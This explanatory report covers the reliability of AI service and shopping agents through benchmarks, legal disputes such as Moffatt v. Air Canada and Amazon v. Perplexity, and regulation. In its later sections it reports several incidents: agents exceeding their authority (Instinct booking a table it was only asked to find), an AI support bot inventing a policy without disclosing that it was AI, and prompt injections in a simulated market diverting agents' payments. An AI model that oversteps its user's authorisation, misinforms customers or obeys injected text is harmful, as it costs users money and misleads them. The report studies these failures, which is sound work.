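C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. The four runs form six pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for this task is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but squaring overestimates pass^2 on average.

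Programmers often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits work where tests can pick out the good attempt, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. If one agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, independently each time, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

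The first agent can make a mistake with any customer. If eight people ask for the same flight change, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result. Anyone affected can usually succeed by trying again, provided they notice the mistake and the agent hasn't already cancelled the wrong ticket. The airline will struggle to fix the problem because the mistakes aren't limited to a particular kind of request.

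Most customers can rely on the second agent, but its failures all fall on the same group, and trying again doesn't help them. Their requests may be too complex for it, such as changing a booking for six passengers. The airline can find such requests by testing and escalate them to human staff.

### From GPT-4o to current models

GPT-4o did best in the original tests, completing 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%. That score would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

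Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's instructions. The shop score fell only from 61% to 57%, which suggests that GPT-4o had mostly relied on common sense. The airline's rules are harder to guess, and the score there fell from 33% to 11%. The researchers also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures at the shop. Just over half involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. In a quarter, the agent took the wrong kind of action. In the rest, it dealt with only part of the request, such as by correcting the address on one order when the customer needed it corrected on all of them.

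Those results are out of date. In *τ²-Bench Airline*, ai-router.triadasite.ru's comparison of recent models, Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 80.2% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a best score of 83.1% on a corrected selection of the original airline tasks.

### When the customer has to act too

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have technical problems. The simulated customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for it, such as reading the status bar or switching off airplane mode. The agent can see the customer's account and turn on roaming, but it can't operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to try.

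A typical task combines several faults, and mobile data stays off until both the agent and the customer have fixed something. A program generated 2,285 such combinations from 15 groups of basic faults, and the researchers selected 114 of them. An agent passes if the phone works at the end.

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Barres and colleagues reran the tasks with the agent also controlling the phone, to measure how much of the difficulty came from guiding a person. This raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for another model, o4-mini. Long tasks were hard in both setups. When the agent had to guide the customer, it completed almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

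Agents did better with a patient office administrator than with an anxious retired librarian who is confused by technical terms. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, with customers whose personality wasn't described than with the librarian, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how agents treat people who find technology difficult.

Wizwand, a site that collects published scores, now lists 100% as the best result for the telecom tasks, so these tasks can no longer distinguish between the best agents.

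In March 2026, Sierra released a harder version, *𝜏³-Bench*, which adds a bank whose rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to find the relevant rule before it can follow it. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. The best result was only 40% even when the agent was given exactly the right documents, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. OpenAI and its competitors have released several stronger models since, so these figures are probably out of date.

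The same release tests agents that talk on the phone. Text agents that reason before they reply completed about 85% of the tasks in this comparison. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many failed at the start of the call because they misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't verify the customer.

### What a correct final record hides

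Mia Li's booking passed, but the published conversation contains two flaws. The agent never asked how many bags she had; it entered three, the free allowance for a gold member, and she confirmed the summary. It also told her that the airline accepts only one certificate "for safety reasons". The policy gives that reason for a different rule, which requires payment methods to be in the customer's profile already.

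Neither flaw affected the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could even process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. An agent could also misstate a company's refund rules, as Air Canada's chatbot did, and leave every record correct.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get the right result in the wrong way. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, all of which have legal rules about procedure. In one example, a customer phones a US bank to report an unauthorised payment. If the bank wants the report confirmed in writing, federal rules require it to say so during the call and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes, but if one of them leaves out this information, its customer may never send the letter.

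Each run received one score for the outcome and another for the procedure. Software checked things such as the order of steps, and a language model judged what the agent had told the customer. Seven models attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. The outcome was right in 69.3% of runs, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure. In banking, agents got the outcome right in 94% of runs but passed on both scores in only 6%.

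The ranking of the models also changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, compared with 64.2% for GPT-5.4, but it passed on both scores in 13.3% of runs, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.4. With 120 runs for each model, differences of this size may be due to chance.

The procedure score is strict: a single failed item, however minor, fails the whole run. The judge doesn't seem to have made the score stricter than intended. In a check of 120 runs, the judge passed slightly more than a human expert did, and the expert agreed with 95% of its decisions to fail a run. But the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. None of the seven models was among the strongest available by October 2026, when the study appeared. The result is good evidence that outcome scores can hide a large problem, but not of how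 large the problem is with the best current agents.

CXBench also has an approval gate: the agent prepares a draft, and software submits it only after the customer confirms the details. Yu and colleagues compared this with a version in which GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself. Excluding the checks on the submission step, the rate at which the agent passed both scores was similar without the gate (18.3%) and with it (20.8%). The gate ensured that customers agreed to the action, but it didn't make the agent tell them everything it should have.

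### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
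- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks certain constraints, and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers designed these measures to be independent of accuracy. For outcome consistency, they calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results across tasks. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The two imaginary agents with 90% accuracy would score 0.64 and 1.

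In one study, 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 attempted airline tasks from τ-bench and tasks from GAIA, a set of general tasks such as web research. Each model attempted each task five times. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over that period, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and very small gains on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

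Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but some models' performance changed when only the wording did. A service agent with this weakness could handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". The most common breach of the airline's constraints was a wrong charge or refund.

Breaches have become rare in the best models. On Princeton's list, the agent with 83.1% accuracy followed all the constraints in 98% of tasks. This is far better than the results in CXBench, but Rabanser and colleagues checked four broad constraints, such as verifying the customer's identity, while CXBench includes dozens of specific duties to inform customers or get their consent.

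The overall reliability score is less useful than its parts. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent uses a similar amount of time and money in each run, and another third on whether it takes similar steps. Customers care mainly about the remaining third, which depends on whether the result is the same. Predictability is more directly useful because a company could have an agent escalate low-confidence cases. On the airline tasks, confidence distinguishes successes from failures better in recent models than in earlier ones.

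### Faults in the tests and in the simulated customers

Some agents failed τ-bench tasks because the tasks were wrong. An outside audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which every kind of agent scored higher on accuracy. Sierra has since corrected many tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used the benchmark to test a training method, reports more than 75 fixes across the roughly 165 airline and shop tasks. Part of the rise in scores since 2024 may therefore reflect better tests, and comparing results from different versions is risky.

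The airline tasks also leave much of the policy untested. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had two language models identify the rules that each task's customer tries to get around. Depending on the model, only 31% or 46% of the rules came up in at least three of the 50 corrected tasks. An agent could misapply most of the others without much effect on its score. The models also gave the tasks poor marks for consistency, but this is less worrying because the marking scheme called for a fuller description of what the agent should do, and many tasks specify only the final result.

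Customers played by a model also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read 200 conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline ones, 40% of the shop's and 16% of the phone company's. Most of the errors were harmless, but 13% of the airline conversations contained one that made the task impossible. If that rate still held, even a perfect agent would score at most about 87% on the airline tasks. The phone company's customers made fewer errors because their tools limited what they could do.

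Simulated customers also differ from real ones in ways that don't show up in an error count. For example, they have no reason to give up in frustration, as some real customers do. Some of their weaknesses are realistic, though. In one conversation, the simulated customer accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking that it matched their request. As Yao and colleagues argue, real customers do this too, and a good agent has to allow for it.

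### Checking the agent's work as it goes

One remedy is to have a second model check each change to the database before it happens. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, compared such a system, PolicyGuard, with a more elaborate one of their own. Their system first turns the company's policy into a flow chart. A second model then tracks progress through the conversation and gives the agent the next step before each reply. It also intercepts a change to the database if the required steps are incomplete.

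The table gives pass^4 for GPT-5.4, the chance that four attempts at the same task all succeed.

| Tasks | No safeguard | Check before each change (PolicyGuard) | Guidance at each step (PolicyGuide) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, all | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Airline, agent must refuse a forbidden change | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Airline, agent must make a permitted change | 19% | 19% | 35% |
| Shop, all | 60% | 61% | 61% |
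| Phone company, all | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The simpler check was very good at preventing forbidden changes, but it didn't help the agent finish legitimate requests. It barely helped at the phone company, where much of the work is telling the customer what to do, so an agent can skip a step without changing the database. Neither system made a significant difference at the shop.

Kang and colleagues also gave the agent the flow chart and let it track its own progress. At the phone company, its pass^4 was 33% on a smaller set of tasks, compared with 68% when the second model tracked progress. At the shop, the agent did worse this way than with the policy alone.

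The guidance helped the agent follow procedure as well as reach the right result. In an audit of the phone company's conversations, the share that reached the right result and completed every required step in order rose from 17.5% to 56.2%. More than two in five still had a wrong result or a step that was missed or out of order.

The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation, so a company with 1.3 million requests a month, the number Klarna has reported, would pay roughly $6 million a year. Customers also have to wait for the second model before each reply. An agent can still make an unauthorised change by ignoring the guidance and trying again, because after the software intercepts one attempt, it lets further ones through until the customer's next message.

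Stronger agents may have less to gain. Both systems raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 on the airline tasks from 72% to 78%. The largest improvement was on the phone company tasks, with an agent that had initially solved only 38% of them on average, far below the best published result.

Reserving the extra checks for difficult requests reduces how many are needed. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) used a small router to look for requests in which several instructions or records interact, such as "exchange it if you have my size, otherwise refund me". Only these requests received a further check before each database change. Agents at the shop handled them more reliably in all three setups tested, but results over all tasks were mixed. Chen and colleagues counted a task as solved if most attempts succeeded, which is a more forgiving standard than pass^k. They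 also describe pass^k as success in at least one attempt, which is the definition of pass@k. A company that confused the two measures could buy an agent that only occasionally gets each request right.

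## Moffatt v. Air Canada: who answers for what an agent says and does

τ-bench's airline is imaginary, so nobody loses money when an agent gets its refund rules wrong. In November 2022 a real airline's chatbot got one wrong, and the customer took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia. Lawyers still cite its decision of February 2024 when a company tries to disown what an automated system told a customer. That system could only reply. The law is less settled for agents that pay refunds, book tables and buy things.

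### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said the policy didn't apply to requests made after the trip.

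Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and emailed the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page. Air Canada didn't refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity argument, the best known in the case, is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's position. He answered that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

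Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- **Duty of care.** The airline owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy.
- **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance.** A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't, or to check one against the other.
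- **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

The airline made the third element easy to prove by giving the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot and arguing only that the right answer was available elsewhere on the site. A company with records of careful testing might contest that element, so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every false statement by a chatbot.

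Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling contains two $10 addition errors in the airline's favour, so by its own figures the award should have been $20 higher.

### How much weight the ruling carries

One person decided the case from documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000, and its orders can be enforced like those of the Provincial Court, but its decisions don't bind courts or later tribunal members. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal academics, called it a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as a milestone, though an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed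 tools.

The ruling also leaves open whether a company can avoid liability by writing into its terms that customers shouldn't rely on its chatbot. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never supplied the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company's support address. "Sam" replied that each subscription covered a single device as a security feature, but Cursor had no such policy. The email did not disclose that Sam was an AI model.

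The user posted the reply on Reddit, and other programmers, who often work on several machines, said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on the forum Hacker News. He traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure, said the user had received a refund, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

No court considered the incident, and few of the customers would have had a strong claim. Someone who bought a second subscription because of Sam's email could have argued negligent misrepresentation much as Moffatt did, but someone who merely cancelled would have struggled to prove a loss, having stopped paying for the product. Cursor suffered most of the harm because it lost customers over a rule it had never made. That gave the company a strong incentive to improve its support, but only because the false rule seemed to affect everyone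 and spread on a public forum. An agent that misstates one person's refund rights in a private chat is unlikely to cause many cancellations.

### When a company's agent gives away too much

If Air Canada's system had been a service agent that could issue refunds, and it had paid Moffatt the difference, the airline would have had to argue for the money's return.

The law of agency deals with similar mistakes by human staff. An employee has **actual authority** to do what the employer has told them to do, or what they reasonably understand the employer to want. They have **apparent authority** when a customer reasonably believes, because of something the employer has said or done, that they may act for the employer. If an airline puts someone in uniform behind a ticket desk, it usually has to honour an ordinary refund they agree to, even if it had forbidden the refund in an internal memo that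 the customer never saw. The airline can still discipline the employee.

These rules formally apply only to people and companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. A court could still ask whether a reasonable customer would have understood the program's message as the company's promise, and would usually reach the same result.

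The company's liability is also limited by what the customer could reasonably believe. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to call this a legally binding offer. He had told the chatbot what to say, and nobody could have believed that the dealer meant it. But a customer could reasonably believe an airline's agent that offered a $300 goodwill payment after a cancelled flight, because airlines do make such payments. If the company had instructed the agent to pay no more than $100, that would not change what the customer could reasonably believe, because the customer cannot see the instruction. The company may have a claim to recover the extra $200 as money paid by mistake, but pursuing the customer would cost more than it brought in. A limit in the payment software would have prevented the loss.

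### What US law says about electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model law from 1999, has rules for contracts made by software. Every US state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records or performances, without review by a person. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual or with another electronic agent. A contract between two agents can be formed even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the resulting terms.

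A company therefore can't escape a sale just by showing that no employee approved it. But the act doesn't make every output binding. Ordinary contract law still determines whether there was a real offer and what it meant, and section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which the comments call a tool. The comments also say that the drafters had in mind programs working within preset limits, and that courts could adapt the definition of an electronic agent if artificial intelligence produced programs that act autonomously, which few courts have had to do.

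Section 10 lets an individual cancel some mistaken transactions with another party's electronic agent. The individual can cancel only if the other party's software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and only if they report it promptly, return what they received and have not benefited from it. The section covers an error "made by the individual", and it is unclear from the wording whether that includes an error by the individual's own assistant. Even if it does, most shops show a confirmation page before payment, and the shop can argue that this gave the assistant a chance to correct the mistake.

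### When a user's assistant buys the wrong thing

The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*). A chatbot would have given Yeh a list of restaurants that he could ignore.

On these facts, Yeh authorised the assistant to search but not to book. The restaurant couldn't know that, because the booking came in his name, with his details, from an assistant he had equipped to make bookings. If a court applied apparent authority, it would probably side with the restaurant, which had kept a table free and done nothing wrong. Disputing the charge with his card company might not help Yeh either. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but a use counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had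 neither actual nor apparent authority.

Yeh might then look to the company behind Instinct. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, reports that its terms of service appoint the service as the user's agent, with power to enter into binding agreements and transactions. The terms also make the user responsible for the consequences, send disputes to binding arbitration and bar class actions, in which many customers sue together. Zeeb writes for a competing assistant, Vellum, and has a commercial reason to emphasise these terms, though Muse's terms also put responsibility on the user.

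Appointing an agent normally gives the user some protection as well. A human agent who books a table after being told only to look for one has exceeded their authority and may owe the client the $200. If the agent is a program, the company that runs it could owe the money instead. In its terms, Instinct claims an agent's power to bind the user while trying to avoid an agent's usual responsibility for misusing that power. A user could argue that a general clause in the terms doesn't override a specific request to find a table. But few people will go to arbitration over $200, and the ban on class actions prevents users with the same complaint from sharing the cost.

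Where a consumer lives can matter more than any of these doctrines. In the EU and the UK, people can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so an unwanted purchase by an assistant is usually a minor problem. The right doesn't cover hotel or restaurant bookings for a particular date, which are among the most common requests to assistants. The United States has no general right to cancel online purchases.

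### Amazon v. Perplexity

An assistant that shops for its user also has to use someone else's website. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

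On 9 March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

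Stockopedia reported that Eric Tung, one of the three appeal judges, suggested at the June hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. The judges rejected this description in their decision of 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" as a person and held that the Assistant is a tool, so they had to identify the person who used it to gain access.

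Their answer depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser then makes the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the store. It lifted the order against Perplexity. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals.

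The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not have to decide whether a user's permission overrides the owner's refusal. It said its ruling was limited to this law and these facts, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now have grounds to sue. A retailer is unlikely to sue many of its own customers, but it can close their accounts.

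The ruling may also protect fewer products than the headlines suggested. Muse, Instinct and OpenAI's dots browse from cloud computers, so the request to the shop comes from the provider's systems rather than the user's laptop. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on a system that contacts another company's servers directly.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to bar Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it bears on the fact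 that decided the appeal.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is back in the district court, where the contract claims will test whether a shop's terms can keep out an assistant sent by a customer. Meanwhile, a shop that can detect an agent can block it without waiting for a ruling, as Amazon did with Muse.

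### What regulators say

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, its guidance for businesses, on 9 March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

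The guidance goes further than *Moffatt* because it covers what a company should do before anyone complains. A business whose agent handles refunds should build in customers' legal rights as well as its own returns policy. Someone with suitable experience should regularly check that the agent's decisions reflect each request, including differences in time limits and amounts. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns period, the business has to correct it quickly. The CMA also says businesses should tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions. Sam's emails would have been hard to defend on that point, since Cursor's users might have questioned a surprising policy sooner if they had known software wrote it.

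The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the laws it explains are. It mainly covers agents that businesses use with their customers, though one of its examples, an agent that finds people the cheapest deals, is close to a personal assistant. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. The guidance doesn't cover who pays when an assistant buys something its user didn't want.

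The European Union has no single rule on this either. Three existing laws each cover part of the problem:

- **The AI Act** has required since August 2026 that systems which deal directly with people make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't decide who pays for a mistake.
- **The new Product Liability Directive** applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not purely financial losses. An assistant that destroyed a family's photographs could fall under it, but a $200 cancellation fee would not.
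- **The directive on unfair contract terms** lets courts disregard terms that weigh too heavily against consumers. A European user could use it to challenge a clause like Instinct's that makes the user answer for everything the assistant does.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree.

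### Whether existing law is enough

The CMA's approach assumes that existing law is mostly adequate. *Moffatt* supports this view, since Rivers decided it without new doctrine. So does the US act on electronic transactions, which covered contracts made without human supervision decades before companies sold AI assistants. McCarthy, a lawyer who had criticised the first ruling in Amazon's favour, welcomed the appeals court's narrow decision for similar reasons. A court that applies old rules to one product at a time is less likely to ban something useful by accident.

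Others see gaps in the law. John Hinderaker, another of the judges who heard Amazon's case, said that the anti-hacking law of 1986 was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. The law requires intentional access, so if an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter, there may be no person who broke the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage, according to Vogel. California already bars companies from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

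For service agents, the existing rule seems sound, but enforcement is weaker. Moffatt waited fifteen months for $812, and he had a screenshot of what the chatbot wrote. If an agent applies the wrong fare rule without telling the customer, the customer may have nothing to show a tribunal. Vogel, who runs EqualAI, an organisation that advises companies on AI governance, described an exercise in which executives worked through a simulated crisis. The imaginary company's records were too thin to reconstruct what its agent had done, and its contracts with suppliers didn't specify who was responsible for an error. Requiring companies to record what their agents do and give customers a copy would help people like Moffatt more than a new kind of liability.

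For personal assistants, existing law may well determine who is responsible, but the result is often harsh for the user. The user is probably liable to the shop, and the terms of service discourage any claim against the assistant's maker. Vogel wants companies to settle in advance who investigates an unauthorised action and how they will compensate users. A voluntary promise would be of little use if the terms of service contradicted it, so legislators could instead make the provider pay when its assistant spends money without the user's approval. That would give the company that designs the approval gate a reason to make it work. It would also lead to disputes over what users had asked for, since "get me a table for Friday" authorises a booking but "see what's free on Friday" doesn't. The assistant's written record of the request could help settle these disputes if the company had to produce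 it.

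## Agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people

An assistant that buys roughly what its user asked for may still pay too much or overlook a better product. This is harder for the user to notice than a table booked without permission, because checking would mean comparing shops and prices, which is the work the user wanted to avoid. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

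### What users leave out

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs after giving his agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 in the cart, which he then checked out. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that the list didn't mention eggs and the agent couldn't explain why it had added them. Smith could have caught the mistake before paying, but he evidently didn't read the cart closely.

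People's requests are usually incomplete, so an agent has to supply what is missing. Someone who wants a television may not think to mention the return period or a child's games console. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes how Visa, the payments company, included this problem in a test of 22 shopping agents. A simulated shopper had a list of requirements for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance and volunteered only some of them. The agent had to ask about the rest and then buy a suitable product.

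In a test with a simulated shopper, AI agents succeeded about 57% of the time overall. The best Gemini and Muse agents reached 82%, a Claude agent 76% and an OpenAI agent 64%. Failures included buying the wrong product and suggesting nothing suitable. The test is a good guide to current agents, although real shoppers may answer questions less patiently.

An agent can also respond to a vague instruction by doing less work. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where inspecting a product's details carried an artificial cost. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that the agents were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price when they faced this cost and had a vague instruction. A user who sees a low price on the receipt may not realise that a larger pack was better value.

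Sellers can take advantage of gaps in a user's instructions. If a user asks only for "a good phone cover", the purchase depends on what the agent treats as signs of quality, and sellers can discover those signs by trying different listings.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A restaurant customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with restaurants, received offers and paid for one. At first the agent didn't know which restaurants could meet the request or what they charged, and the restaurants' agents didn't know the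 customer's budget.

The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus its price:

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

Each customer's gain is *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of a satisfactory order, set at twice the average price of the dishes. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price paid. If a dish costs $11 on average, *V* is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with everything they asked for gains $12, and one who pays $10 at a restaurant that lacks the live music they wanted loses $10. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers. The formula gives no value to an order that misses a requirement, although most people would still get something out of the meal.

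When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business that offered the right items, regardless of its amenities.

When a search returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so a longer list mainly gave them more chances to contact the wrong ones.

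The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, although their own figures for GPT-4.1 with contractors, 60% against 13.3%, make it about 4.5-fold. Accepting the first offer does the customer no harm when the offers are equally good. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions, so they would have missed a better offer that arrived a moment later. Businesses in such a market would have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

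In another test, businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and the prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Sonnet 4.5 shows that an agent can resist manipulation and still compare offers poorly. These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

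### What makes an agent pick a product

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an ordinary-looking mock online shop and studied what an AI agent bought there. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so any effect on the agent's choices came from those changes and not from the product's quality.

The researchers analysed the results with a standard model of choice. Each product gets a score based on its features, and its chance of selection is *e* raised to that score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all products on the page. A feature that adds *b* to the score multiplies the odds of selection by *e*ᵇ. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shop's "Overall Pick" label added 1.897 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its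 chance to about 43%.

The table shows how three changes would affect a product that each model chose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
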